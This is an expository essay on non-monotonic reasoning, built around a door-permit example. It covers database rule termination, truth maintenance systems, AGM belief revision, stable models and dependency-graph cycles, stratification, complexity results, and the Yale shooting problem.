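Baralis and Widom give the example of two rules for a bank. One sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500 and a rate above 0%. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so the older test draws arrows in both directions, finds a cycle, and can't guarantee termination. Baralis and Widom's method checks the effect of one rule's action against the other rule's condition. A rate that has just been set to 0% can't be between 1% and 2%, so the method removes the arrow from the first rule to the second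 and certifies that the pair terminates.

The method also shows that some pairs of rules are confluent when the older test can't. A third rule raises the interest rate for customers in San Francisco, but only on accounts with more than 5,000. It can't interfere with the rule for balances below 500, because no account falls under both.

The improved method is still conservative. Suppose an account has a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5%. If the low-balance rule fires first, the rate goes to 0% and the other rule no longer applies. If the other rule fires first, the rate goes to 2% and then to 0%. The account ends up the same either way, but the two rules fail the test for commuting because the low-balance rule can stop the other one from firing.

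Loops that end on their own also cause false alarms. For example, a designer may want a rule that adds one unit to an order until the order reaches the minimum size. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that such cycles arise naturally, and that a test requiring a graph without cycles can't approve them. Their method uses constraints on the data to show that many of these loops end.

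Baralis and Widom's method has to determine whether any data could satisfy a given combination of conditions. No procedure can decide this for all the conditions that a database language can express, so a test that never approves an unsafe rule set must reject some safe ones, however much it is refined. Baralis and Widom also knew of little work of this kind on traditional expert systems, where people considered predicting termination and confluence less important than in databases.

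### Keeping the reasons

After rule A has fired, working memory contains "permit" but no record of why. If Ann leaves the company and a clerk deletes "employee", her permit stays, because no rule removes it. Doyle's truth maintenance system, which he described in a 1979 paper, avoids this by keeping the reasons for each conclusion. It works alongside a problem solver, the part of the program that draws inferences, and records each one as a justification.

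Every statement has a label, IN if the program currently believes it and OUT if it doesn't. Each justification for a statement lists which statements have to be IN and which have to be OUT, and the statement is IN if at least one of its justifications is satisfied. OUT doesn't mean false, so a statement and its negation can both be OUT. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stresses this difference between not believing a statement and believing its negation.

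The three original door rules give these justifications:

| Conclusion | Has to be IN | Has to be OUT |
|---|---|---|
| permit | employee | suspended |
| suspended | flagged | cleared |
| cleared | reviewed | nothing |

Suppose that "employee", "flagged" and "reviewed" are premises, which are IN without needing support from other statements. Then "cleared" is IN, "suspended" is OUT and "permit" is IN. Now the office discovers that the review was about somebody else and withdraws "reviewed". The system proceeds as follows:

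1. "Reviewed" has lost its only support and becomes OUT.
2. The system looks up which justifications mention "reviewed" and finds the one for "cleared". "Cleared" has no other justification, so it becomes OUT.
3. The justification for "suspended" requires "cleared" to be OUT. This is now the case and "flagged" is IN, so "suspended" becomes IN.
4. The justification for "permit" requires "suspended" to be OUT, so "permit" becomes OUT.
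5. No justification mentions "permit", and the system stops.

Withdrawing one premise has removed two conclusions and added one. The system keeps the justifications of statements that are OUT, so if the review turns out to be genuine, the system can restore the old labels without the problem solver repeating any inference.

The system must not keep conclusions that are supported only by each other in a circle. Suppose Ann has a flag of her own, Bob has one because he shares her badge, and the badge rule also gives Ann a flag because of Bob's. If the office withdraws Ann's own flag, a simple check would still find a justification for each person's flag, because each rests on the other. To avoid keeping both, the system suspends the labels of everything that depended on the withdrawn premise, then restores only what it can support from outside the circle. The result is a stable model of the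 corresponding logic program, provided that the system doesn't also have to deal with contradictions.

Recorded reasons can also save work. De Kleer describes a search for the values of three variables, each 0 or 1, with a long calculation for each variable. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these calculations. A program that goes back to its most recent choice whenever it meets a contradiction needs 14. Eight of the 14 are avoidable, because they repeat earlier results or come from changing a variable that had nothing to do with the contradiction. A program that looks up the reasons for a contradiction can go straight back to a choice that helped cause it.

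### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's labels describe one set of beliefs at a time, so if the office wants to know what would follow without the review, the program has to withdraw "reviewed", change the labels, and later change them back. For the same reason, it has to remove every contradiction before it continues. De Kleer found this a serious handicap in his work on electronic circuits, which required him to compare incompatible possibilities side by side. His assumption-based system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

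This example is modelled on one of de Kleer's. Let R be the assumption that a badge reader is accurate and C the assumption that a camera is accurate. The badge reader records Ann in the office, and the camera records her in the car park. If both are accurate, the security log is reliable. Then somebody adds that Ann can't be in two places at once.

| Statement | Label before the addition | Label after it |
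|---|---|---|
| Ann is in the office | {R} | {R} |
| Ann is in the car park | {C} | {C} |
| Ann is on company premises | {R}, {C} | {R}, {C} |
| The security log is reliable | {R, C} | no sets |

The system records that R and C contradict each other and removes the set {R, C} from every label. Only the statement about the security log loses its support, whereas in classical logic every statement would now follow. In default logic, with R and C as defaults, the addition splits one extension into two.

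If the office stops trusting the badge reader, no label has to change. A statement still holds if the office accepts every assumption in at least one of the sets in its label. The statement that Ann is on company premises therefore still holds, because {C} is enough, but the statement that she is in the office does not. De Kleer could say that his system avoids retraction altogether, since withdrawing an assumption only means checking the same labels against a different set of accepted assumptions.

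TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* lists four properties that labels need for these answers to be right. A label is consistent if none of its sets leads to a contradiction, and sound if the statement follows from each of them. It is complete if every consistent set from which the statement follows contains one of the label's sets. It is minimal if none of its sets contains another, which is why {R, C} doesn't appear in the label for "Ann is on company premises".

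The drawback is that even twenty assumptions have 1,048,576 possible combinations, although most labels mention few of them. De Kleer recommended the method for tasks in which a program must explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions anyway. Troubleshooting a circuit is a good example. The program assumes that each component works and predicts measurements on that basis. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components that the prediction relied on is faulty.

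### Which belief to give up

The system can tell from the labels that the badge reader and the camera can't both be accurate, but not which one is wrong. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a general theory of how a reasoner should change its beliefs, now called AGM after their initials.

Suppose a guard believes three things:

- p: Ann is an employee.
- q: Ann has completed her safety training.
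- If p and q, then r, where r says that Ann's badge opens the laboratory.

The guard then learns that the badge doesn't open the laboratory, so "not r" is true. His three beliefs together imply r, so he must give up at least one, and giving up any one is enough. If he keeps q and the rule, it follows that Ann isn't an employee. If he keeps p and the rule, it follows that she hasn't completed the training. If he keeps p and q, it follows that the rule is false. Each outcome is consistent, and logic gives no reason to choose one over another.

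AGM describes beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from its members. There are three operations on K. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences without checking for contradictions. Contraction, K − p, removes enough for p no longer to follow. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent. A formula named after the philosopher Isaac Levi connects them:

K ∗ p = (K − ¬p) + p.

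To accept p, the reasoner first stops believing "not p" and then adds p. The difficult choices are all in the contraction.

The theory has eight postulates for revision. Among other things, they require the result to contain the new information and to be consistent unless the new information is itself contradictory. If the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the reasoner must add it and keep everything else. The postulates allow all three of the guard's options. They also allow a method that, whenever there is a conflict, keeps only the new information and its consequences. A guard who used this method would discard everything he believed about the office because of one faulty badge.

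The postulates leave open which beliefs to give up. An entrenchment order settles this because it ranks beliefs by how unwilling the reasoner is to give them up. Suppose the guard is most confident of the rule, less confident that Ann is an employee, and least confident that she completed her training. He then gives up the belief about her training and concludes that she didn't complete it. If his beliefs about her employment and training tie for the lowest rank, he can give up both and conclude only that at least one is false.

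Someone has to provide the order. Starting from the same beliefs and learning the same fact, a personnel officer who trusts the staff records may conclude that the rule about badges has exceptions, while a technician who programmed the lock may conclude that the records are wrong. A designer can write a general policy, such as trusting newer records over older ones, but this is a judgement about the office and its records, and the designer can't derive it from the beliefs it ranks. The reasoner will also need an order for the next revision, and AGM's postulates don't specify how the order should change after each one.

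Unlike truth maintenance, AGM doesn't separate premises from conclusions. This can matter because of recovery, one of AGM's postulates for contraction, under which a reasoner who gives up a belief and then adds it again should regain all the original beliefs. Suppose a clerk believes that George is German and therefore European. He gives up the belief that George is European, so he must also give up the belief that George is German. Later he learns that George is Austrian, and therefore European after all. Recovery would bring back the belief that George is German, for which the clerk has no reason. In a truth maintenance system, the new belief that George is European would have its own justification and wouldn't restore the premise that George is German.

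The right conclusion also depends on whether new information corrects an old belief or reports a change in the world. Suppose the guard knows that Ann or Bob was in the building at five o'clock. If he learns that Ann was out at five, he can conclude that Bob was in. If he learns only that Ann is out at six, he can't conclude anything about Bob, since Ann may have been the one inside at five and left afterwards. A program that stores "Ann or Bob is in" and receives "Ann is not in" can't choose between these conclusions unless it also records the times. This is the frame problem again, because the program has to determine what stayed the same between five and six.

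### Changed premises or a changed order

If "permit" was among the program's conclusions yesterday but is missing today, the facts or rules may have changed, or the program may have processed the same ones in a different order. To tell which, one can rerun the program on yesterday's facts and rules, varying only the order. If "permit" appears in some runs but not in others, order alone can explain the difference.

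The order in which rules fire can change the result even when no rule deletes anything. Suppose a production system runs the three original door rules forwards from "employee" and "flagged". If the permit rule fires first, it tests "not suspended" before "suspended" is in working memory, so the system asserts "permit". The rule for "suspended" fires next, and the person ends up with both a permit and a suspension. If the rule for "suspended" fires first, it blocks the permit, and the result matches the rules' only stable model.

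A truth maintenance system corrects this mistake, because "permit" becomes OUT as soon as "suspended" becomes IN. But when the rules allow two coherent outcomes, the same facts and rules can still produce different labels depending on the order in which they were added. This happens with the extra rule "cleared if not suspended" if the system changes its labels only when they stop being valid. If the office flags an employee and then adds the rule, "suspended" is already IN, so the new rule has no effect and the person stays suspended. If the office adds the rule first, "cleared" is already IN when the flag arrives, so the person keeps the permit.

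Rules that only add facts and contain no "not" don't have this problem, which is useful in distributed programs, where messages can arrive in any order. For other rules, a designer can make the order part of the input by giving each rule a priority and each fact a time of arrival. If these settle every choice the interpreter makes, the same input always leads to the same result. But then the facts and rules alone aren't enough to predict whether Ann gets her permit, because the answer also depends on the priorities and on when the clerk entered each fact.

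## Why do the rules one by one not tell you what the whole will conclude?

If stable models define the system's conclusions, Ann's permit doesn't depend on the order of events, because a program has the same stable models whatever the order of its rules and facts. But the designer still can't work out those conclusions by reading the rules one at a time. The rule for "permit" uses only "employee" and "suspended", but whether it applies can depend on the rule "cleared if reviewed", which uses neither.

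### Counting negations

To find out how a fact affects a distant conclusion, one can draw the program's dependency graph. It has an arrow from atom u to atom v if u occurs in the body of a rule for v. The arrow is negative if u occurs there under "not", and positive otherwise. The three door rules give five arrows:

| Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|
| employee → permit | positive |
| suspended → permit | negative |
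| flagged → suspended | positive |
| cleared → suspended | negative |
| reviewed → cleared | positive |

The only path from "flagged" to "permit" runs through "suspended" and has one negative arrow, so adding "flagged" can remove "permit" but never produce it. The only path from "reviewed" to "permit" has two negative arrows, which cancel out, so a review can produce a permit but never remove one. If the office lets people appeal against a review and changes the last rule to "cleared if reviewed and not appealed", the path from "appealed" to "permit" has three negative arrows. An appeal can therefore remove a permit but never produce one.

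The rule "cleared if reviewed" could appear unchanged in a program where a review makes people lose their permits. Its effect on "permit" depends on how many negations lie between the rule and "permit", and those negations are in other rules.

Apt and Bol distinguish between depending on something evenly, along a path with an even number of negative arrows, and depending on it oddly. Both can be true at once. Suppose the security team wants to interview people who have a flag, and the office adds the rule "permit if flagged and escorted" to the original three. There is now a path from "flagged" to "permit" without any negation, as well as the old path with one. The effect of a flag then depends on the other facts:

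| Other facts | Permit without a flag | Permit with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| employee | yes | no |
| escorted | no | yes |
| employee, escorted | yes | yes |

A computer can quickly check whether both kinds of path exist, even in a large program. If there is only one kind and the graph has no cycles, the designer knows whether a new fact can only support the conclusion or only undermine it, so the result of one test also determines the result in other cases. With the original rules, an employee with a flag and a review gets a permit, so an employee with a review and no flag must get one too. The escort rule makes this kind of inference unsafe, because an escorted visitor with a flag gets in but the same visitor without a flag doesn't.

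### A program that never comes to rest

None of these paths leads back to its starting point. Suppose that the security team also wants to check every new permit, and the office adds "flagged if permit" to the original three rules. Take an employee without a review, so that "employee" is true and "cleared" is false. The remaining conditions are:

- permit if not suspended
- flagged if permit
- suspended if flagged

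A permit leads to a flag, the flag leads to a suspension, and the suspension rules out the permit. But without a permit there is no flag and no suspension, so nothing rules out the permit.

Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog*, analyse programs like this as Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman and René Thomas introduced as models of how genes regulate one another. Each atom is a variable with the value 1 for true or 0 for false. At every step the network recomputes all the atoms at once from the previous state. An atom becomes 1 if the body of at least one of its rules was true in that state, and 0 otherwise. With p for "permit", f for "flagged", s for "suspended", and a prime for the next value, the example becomes

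p′ = ¬s, f′ = p, s′ = f.

There are eight possible states, written here in the order permit, flagged, suspended:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000 | 100 |
| 100 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 011 |
| 011 | 001 |
| 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 101 | 010 |

Six of the states form one cycle, from 000 through 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001 back to 000. The other two, 010 and 101, lead to each other. No state leads to itself, so the network never stops changing.

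A state that leads to itself is a fixed point. According to Trinh and colleagues, Katsumi Inoue pointed out in 2011 that the fixed points of the network correspond exactly to the models of Clark's completion. Every stable model is also a model of the completion, so a program without a fixed point has no stable model. But a fixed point may not be a stable model. When Ann and Bob each have a flag only because the other does, the state is a fixed point, but it isn't a stable model because the support is circular.

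It would be hard to find a faulty rule in the example. If the designer leaves out any one of the three, the other two have exactly one stable model for the same employee:

| Rule left out | Stable model |
|---|---|
| flagged if permit | employee, permit |
| suspended if flagged and not cleared | employee, permit, flagged |
| permit if employee and not suspended | employee |

Testing the rules one at a time, or even in pairs, would not reveal the problem.

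Predicting whether "permit" is 1 at a given moment requires knowing the starting state and the number of updates. From 000, "permit" is 1 after one, two or three updates and 0 after four, five or six, and then the pattern repeats. The method of updating also matters. If the network recomputes only one atom at a time, always picking one whose value is out of date, any update from 010 or 101 leads into the cycle of six states. The network then no longer alternates between 010 and 101, but it still never reaches a stable state.

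Adding a fact can make the network settle. If the office adds "reviewed", the person is cleared, "suspended" stays at 0, and the network settles with a permit and a flag. If the office instead adds "flagged" as a fact, the network settles with a flag, a suspension and no permit.

### Odd and even cycles

The trouble comes from a cycle in the dependency graph, which runs from "permit" to "flagged" to "suspended" and back to "permit", and has one negative arrow. If we assume that "permit" is true and follow the cycle, we conclude that it is false, and if we assume that it is false, we conclude that it is true. The same happens on any cycle with an odd number of negative arrows, unless something outside the cycle fixes the value of one of its atoms, as the review did.

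The rule "cleared if not suspended" creates a different kind of cycle. "Suspended" and "cleared" each have a negative arrow to the other, and the two negations cancel out, so whichever value we assume for "suspended", we get the same value back. This is why that program had two stable models, one for each value.

Trinh and colleagues prove general versions of these observations for Datalog programs with negation. These are finite sets of rules that may contain variables but no function symbols, so they concern only finitely many atoms. A cycle is odd if it has an odd number of negative arrows and even otherwise. The results about stable models are:

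- If the graph has no odd cycle, the program has at least one stable model.
- If the graph has no even cycle, the program has at most one stable model.
- If every even cycle passes through at least one atom in a set U, the program has at most 2^|U| stable models, where |U| is the number of atoms in U.

The existence result for stable models is older, and Turner, in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, attributes it to François Fages. Trinh and colleagues extend it to regular models, which leave as few atoms undefined as possible. They show that without odd cycles, the regular models leave nothing undefined and are the same as the stable models. Without even cycles, there is exactly one regular model. The example with "flagged if permit" has only an odd cycle, and its one regular model leaves "permit", "flagged" and "suspended" undefined.

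A graph without cycles meets both conditions, so the program has exactly one stable model. A program with cycles can fail a condition and still have exactly one. A cycle without negative arrows counts as even, since zero is an even number. Ann and Bob's badge rules form such a cycle, so the uniqueness result doesn't apply to them, although they have only one stable model. A program with an odd cycle can also have exactly one stable model, because a fact may settle whether a statement in the cycle is true.

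The set U in the third result is a feedback vertex set for the even cycles. The bound makes sense because once we fix the truth values of the atoms in U, no even cycle still allows a choice, and there is at most one way to settle everything else. The door program with "cleared if not suspended" has one even cycle, which passes through "suspended". U can therefore contain just "suspended", which gives a bound of two, the actual number of stable models. If stable models may leave atoms undefined, each atom in U has three possible values and the bound becomes 3^|U|. The program reaches this bound too, because it has a third model that leaves "suspended", "cleared" and "permit" undefined.

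Earlier bounds depended on the number of rules or the number of even cycles. For a program with n rules, counting every instance of a rule separately, Cholewinski and Truszczynski proved a bound of 3^(n/3). For 1,000 rules, this bound has 160 digits. If every even cycle in such a program passes through at least one of ten atoms, the new bound is 1,024.

But the bound gives only the maximum number of stable models. Trinh and colleagues give a program of four rules with a single even cycle, so the bound is two, but the program has no stable model because it also contains an odd cycle.

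The graph doesn't fully determine the conclusions either. Take the fact "flagged" and the rule "suspended if flagged and not cleared". Suppose one designer adds a single rule:

- cleared if not flagged and not suspended

Another designer adds two rules instead:

- cleared if not flagged
- cleared if not suspended

Both programs have the same dependency graph, with the same signs. In the single-rule version, the flag prevents the person from being cleared, so "suspended" is true in the only stable model. In the two-rule version, the person is cleared if not suspended and suspended if not cleared, so there are two stable models. A sharper theorem by Trinh and colleagues covers programs, like the single-rule version, in which each atom is the head of at most one rule. Such a program has at most one stable model if, for every even cycle, some atom has a positive arrow to one member of the cycle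 and a negative arrow to another, and neither arrow belongs to the cycle. "Flagged" is such an atom, because it blocks "cleared" when it is true and "suspended" when it is false.

Knowing that a stable model exists may also do little to help predict a program's conclusions. Suppose a program's graph has at least one arrow, a path from every atom to every other, no odd cycle, and no cycle made up only of positive arrows. Trinh and colleagues show that such a program always has two stable models where each atom is true in one and false in the other. A sceptical reasoner therefore concludes none of the atoms.

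Experts have made mistakes about these conditions. In 1994, Jia-Huai You and Li-Yan Yuan published similar claims for a wider class of programs, including some with infinitely many atoms. Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Conditions for the Existence, Unicity and Number of Regular Models*, presented their own theorems as generalising the finite cases of those results. In their longer paper on Datalog, they report that the 1994 proof relied on a false assumption, namely that a standard way of simplifying programs never creates an even cycle. Their counterexample has three rules:

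- a if c
- b if c
- c if not a and not b

Every cycle in this program is odd. The simplification replaces "c" in the rules for a and b with the conditions for c. Both rules then have the body "not a and not b", so a and b have negative arrows to each other and form an even cycle. The new proofs establish the claims for finite programs in a different way. Trinh and colleagues describe the question as still open for programs in general.

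### Rules that seem irrelevant

We can predict "permit" by studying only the atoms that have a path to it if an atom's truth value depends only on the part of the program that the atom depends on. Apt and Bol report that Jürgen Dix called this property relevance and held that every reasonable semantics should have it.

Under stable model semantics, a new rule can change whether a statement is true even if the statement doesn't depend on that rule. Suppose a programmer wants the entry system to log a permit only if it hasn't been logged yet, and writes "logged if permit and not logged". "Permit" doesn't depend on "logged", but when "permit" is true, the rule reduces to "logged if not logged", which no guess can satisfy. The new rule therefore eliminates every stable model that contains "permit".

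For an employee without a flag, the original door program had one stable model, and now it has none. Every atom is then a sceptical consequence by definition, because there is no stable model in which it is false. In the version with "cleared if not suspended" and a flag, the logging rule eliminates the model with the permit and leaves the one with the suspension, so "suspended" changes from a merely credulous consequence to a sceptical one.

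The well-founded semantics does have relevance. For the employee without a flag, it leaves "logged" undefined and still makes "permit" true.

### Programs in layers

The classic way to avoid having no stable model, or more than one, is to forbid cycles through "not". A program is stratified if no cycle in its dependency graph contains a negative arrow. Apt and Bol trace the idea to Ashok Chandra and David Harel's work on database queries.

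A stratified program can run in layers. The designer places the head of each rule no lower than any of the rule's conditions, and higher than every condition under "not". For the original door rules, "employee", "flagged", "reviewed" and "cleared" can go in the bottom layer, "suspended" in the middle and "permit" at the top. The system finishes each layer before starting the next. When it reaches "not cleared", it has already derived everything it will derive about "cleared", so any "cleared" atom missing at that point stays missing. Designers can sometimes choose the layers in several ways, but the result is always the same, and it is the program's only stable model.

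Turner describes a more general method of splitting a program into layers, which also works when "not" occurs in cycles. The method solves the bottom layer, substitutes the result into the layer above, and continues upwards. With "cleared if not suspended", the layer containing "suspended" and "cleared" has two solutions, and both must be carried upwards. An upper layer may have no solution for one of them, as happens with the logging rule. In a stratified program, each layer has exactly one solution, because it contains no "not" once the results from the lower layers are substituted.

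Like the tests for termination and confluence, stratification rejects some programs that work. For programs with variables, Apt and Bol draw the graph between relations such as "is even" instead of between individual atoms such as "4 is even". In one of their examples, the program states that 0 is even and that a number's successor is even if the number is not. The relation "is even" depends negatively on itself, so the program isn't stratified. But whether 4 is even depends only on whether 3 is, and so on down to 0, so no atom depends on itself. Teodor Przymusinski therefore proposed local stratification, which applies the test to individual atoms and accepts this program.

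The local test can still fail if the programmer phrases the same definition differently. Suppose the rule is "y is even if y is the successor of x and x is not even", with a separate list of successors. One instance of this rule, "0 is even if 0 is the successor of 0 and 0 is not even", creates an odd cycle, although it can never apply because 0 isn't its own successor.

A stratified program can still be non-monotonic. The original door rules are stratified, yet their answer changed from yes to no and back as facts arrived. Stratification is also easy to lose. Adding either "flagged if permit" or "cleared if not suspended" closes a cycle through a negation, though each rule looks harmless by itself. Whoever adds a rule therefore has to check it against the whole graph. A computer can do this quickly if it has all the rules, including those that other departments maintain.

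### How much computation a prediction takes

The simplest way to predict a small program's conclusions is to compute them. How well this works for larger programs depends on the kind of rules they use.

Rules without variables or "not" take the least computation. For each rule, a computer can store a count of the conditions it hasn't derived yet. When it derives an atom, it subtracts one from the count of every rule that has that atom as a condition, and when a rule's count reaches zero, it derives the rule's head. It handles each condition only once, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the program. The same method works layer by layer for stratified programs without variables. Even with millions of rules, you can predict what these programs will conclude by running them.

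If "not" can occur anywhere, deciding whether a program without variables has a stable model is NP-complete. A computer can use the reduct to check a guess in linear time, but every known method of finding a correct guess takes exponential time in the worst case. A program with 60 atoms under "not" has more than 10^18 combinations of truth values for them. Answer set solvers rule out most combinations without trying them and can solve many large programs, but nobody can guarantee that they will solve a new one in a reasonable time. Trinh and colleagues cite a proof by Seitzer and Schlipf that the problem remains NP-complete even if each atom is the head of at most one rule. A designer can therefore limit every atom to one rule and still have a program whose conclusions are hard to compute.

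The difficulty also depends on what is being predicted. One stable model without "permit" is enough to show that "permit" is not a sceptical consequence. Showing that it is one requires ruling out all such models, and no known kind of evidence for this is always short.

Default logic is harder still, even without variables. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that its main reasoning problems are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Even checking a guess is difficult, because it requires deciding what follows from a set of formulas in classical logic. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński note that if a computer could answer any such classical question in a single step, the problems would still be as hard as NP-complete problems or their complements, because the computer would have to search for the right set of defaults. So even a perfect theorem prover would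 not make the conclusions easy to predict. In return, designers can express some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly in default logic than in classical logic.

Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński also doubt that anyone can build a general procedure that examines only the defaults relevant to a given question. An extension has to apply every applicable default in the theory, and a theory may have no extension. In the worst case, someone who asks about Ann's permit has to examine every default to make sure that an extension exists. They point out that this obstacle disappears when all the defaults are normal, meaning that each one's justification is the same as its consequent, because such a theory always has an extension. But it may have several, as in the Nixon example, where both defaults are normal.

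Once default logic includes "all" and "some", no procedure can confirm every correct conclusion, even with unlimited time. In classical first-order logic, a search through all possible proofs eventually finds a proof of any statement that follows, although it may run forever if the statement doesn't follow. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. Reiter showed in 1980 that first-order default logic isn't even semi-decidable. Suppose a theory has no facts and a single default, which concludes "permit" if "not A" is consistent, where A is any first-order statement that doesn't mention permits. Then "permit" is a conclusion exactly when A is not a theorem of classical logic. If a procedure could eventually confirm every correct default conclusion, we could run it alongside a search for a proof of A. One of the two would always succeed, so we could decide whether any given statement is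 a theorem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

These are worst cases, but people can also fail to predict what a small theory will conclude. In the 1980s, researchers found that a few axioms about a loaded gun, now known as the Yale shooting problem, had an extension they hadn't intended.

### Monotonic systems can be hard to predict too

A critic could reply that this difficulty comes from how much a language can express and is not special to non-monotonic reasoning. Classical first-order logic is monotonic, yet no procedure decides in general what follows from its axioms. A few axioms about whole numbers have consequences that took mathematicians centuries to find. Even rules without "not" can describe the steps of any computer program if they contain function symbols, so predicting whether they will ever yield "finished" is as hard as predicting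 whether the program will stop.

Monotonicity and ease of computation are separate matters. A stratified program without variables is non-monotonic but can be evaluated in linear time, whereas first-order logic is monotonic but undecidable. An answer derived in a monotonic system still holds when rules are added, while one derived in a non-monotonic system may not.

Suppose the permit rule were "permit if employee and trained". A proof that Ann gets a permit would consist of two facts and one rule. The proof might take a long time to find, but anyone could check it without reading the other rules, and no added fact or rule could invalidate it.

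To support the conclusion "permit" from the rule "permit if employee and not suspended", the evidence must include every rule for "suspended" and show that each one fails. If a rule fails because of a "not", as it does when Ann has a flag and a review, the evidence must also show that "cleared" succeeds. It must also show that the list of rules for "suspended" is complete, since another department may have added "suspended if badge expired". For stable models of programs with cycles, checking the rules for "suspended" and the atoms they depend on isn't enough, because a logging rule elsewhere can eliminate the model.

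The critic's argument about negative predictions is stronger. Even in a monotonic system, the prediction that the system will *not* conclude "permit" depends on every rule, and a single new rule can overturn it. Monotonicity therefore gives no lasting guarantee to an engineer whose main concern is that the door never opens for the wrong person. I think this objection is correct and limits how useful monotonicity is. Adding rules to a monotonic system can produce new conclusions but can't remove existing ones, whereas adding rules to a non-monotonic system can do both.

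The same difference appears when someone stops a computation early. If no rule contains "not" and the network starts with every atom at 0, updates can only switch atoms on, so a network with n atoms stops changing after at most n updates. A person who runs out of time before then has an incomplete list of conclusions, but every item on it is correct. In the example with "flagged if permit", a person who starts from 000 and stops after three updates finds a permit, but the fourth update removes it.

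## Have experts predicted what their own theories would conclude?

The best-known case of experts failing to predict what their own theory would conclude is the Yale shooting problem, which has only four axioms. In 1984, McCarthy proposed solving the frame problem with circumscription, his method of drawing conclusions from minimal models. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University then applied his proposal to a scenario with a man and a loaded gun, and found that it didn't imply that shooting the man kills him.

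Hanks and McDermott published the result in 1986 in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, where they complained that hardly anyone had checked whether non-monotonic logics gave the conclusions people expected. Logicians studied the technical properties of these logics, while people with practical problems used default rules intuitively and hoped that the logic would support their conclusions.

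### Circumscribing abnormality

To express rules with exceptions, McCarthy circumscribed a predicate "abnormal", so that as few things as possible are abnormal. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* gives an example with three axioms: birds fly unless they are abnormal, emus are abnormal, and Tweety is a bird. Nothing has to be abnormal, so nothing is abnormal in the minimal models, and it follows that Tweety flies and isn't an emu. If we add that Tweety is an emu, he is abnormal in every model. He then flies in some minimal models and not in others, because the axioms don't say that abnormal birds can't fly.

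McCarthy expressed circumscription as an extra axiom. If A(P) is a theory about a property P, the circumscribed theory is

A(P) ∧ ∀p [A(p) ∧ ∀x (p(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → p(x))].

The part after A(P) means that if a property p also satisfies the theory, and everything with p has P, then everything with P has p, so no narrower property satisfies the theory. Suppose the theory's only assumption is that a and b have P. To get a conclusion, someone has to choose a useful p, such as "is a or is b". This p satisfies the theory, and everything with p has P, so everything with P is a or b. When P is abnormality, McCarthy also let the other predicates change, so that a smaller set of abnormal things could go with different facts about the world.

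### Load, wait, shoot

In Hanks and McDermott's story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man whom McCarthy later called Fred. T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e happens in s. AB(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to e in s, or roughly that something about e happening in s stops f from being true. The axioms are:

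1. T(ALIVE, S0). Fred is alive at the start.
2. ∀s T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s)). After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. ∀s [T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))]. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun ends his being alive and makes him dead.
4. ∀f, e, s [T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))]. A fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

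Loading leads from S0 to S1, waiting from S1 to S2, and shooting from S2 to S3. No axiom mentions waiting, because Hanks and McDermott intended nothing to happen during it.

Classical deduction gives only that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. It doesn't even give that Fred is alive in S1, since the axioms don't rule out that loading a gun kills people. Circumscribing AB is supposed to fill these gaps. The expected reasoning goes forwards in time:

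1. Nothing forces loading to end Fred's life, so assume that it doesn't. He is then alive in S1, and the gun is loaded by axiom 2.
2. Nothing forces waiting to change anything, so assume that it doesn't. In S2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded.
3. By axiom 3, the shot is abnormal with respect to "alive", and Fred is dead in S3.

But the same assumptions are also available in the opposite order:

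1. Assume that the shot in S2 doesn't end Fred's life.
2. By axiom 3, the gun can't be loaded in S2, because the shot would then have been abnormal.
3. The gun was loaded in S1. By axiom 4, it would still be loaded in S2 if waiting had been normal, so waiting was abnormal with respect to "loaded".
4. Assume that neither loading nor waiting ends Fred's life. He is then alive in S1 and S2, and by the first assumption he is alive in S3.

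| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

(The gun is still loaded after the shot in the first model because no axiom says that firing empties it.)

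Each model has one abnormality among the three events of the story, and no model has fewer. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, the shot is abnormal, and otherwise the wait is. Both models are therefore minimal, and a statement follows from the circumscribed theory only if it is true in both. The theory implies that Fred is alive in S2, but not that the gun is still loaded then. It implies only that Fred is alive or dead in S3.

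Circumscription was supposed to rule out the possibility of a bridge that the missionaries and cannibals puzzle doesn't mention. Mott points out that it was embarrassing when circumscription couldn't rule out a gun unloading itself while the murderer waits.

### One default that conflicts with itself

Default logic has the same problem. Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with a default whose justification and consequent are both ¬AB(f, e, s), for every fact, event and situation. The resulting theory has two extensions, which match the two minimal models. McDermott and Doyle's non-monotonic logic also gives both outcomes. Hanks and McDermott then rewrote the story in a different notation for time and got the same result in all three logics.

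The experts hadn't expected the shooting story to have several extensions. The two defaults about Nixon obviously conflict, but the shooting story has only one default, which always concludes that something is normal. The conflict arises because, given the axioms, assuming that one event is normal lets one deduce that another is abnormal.

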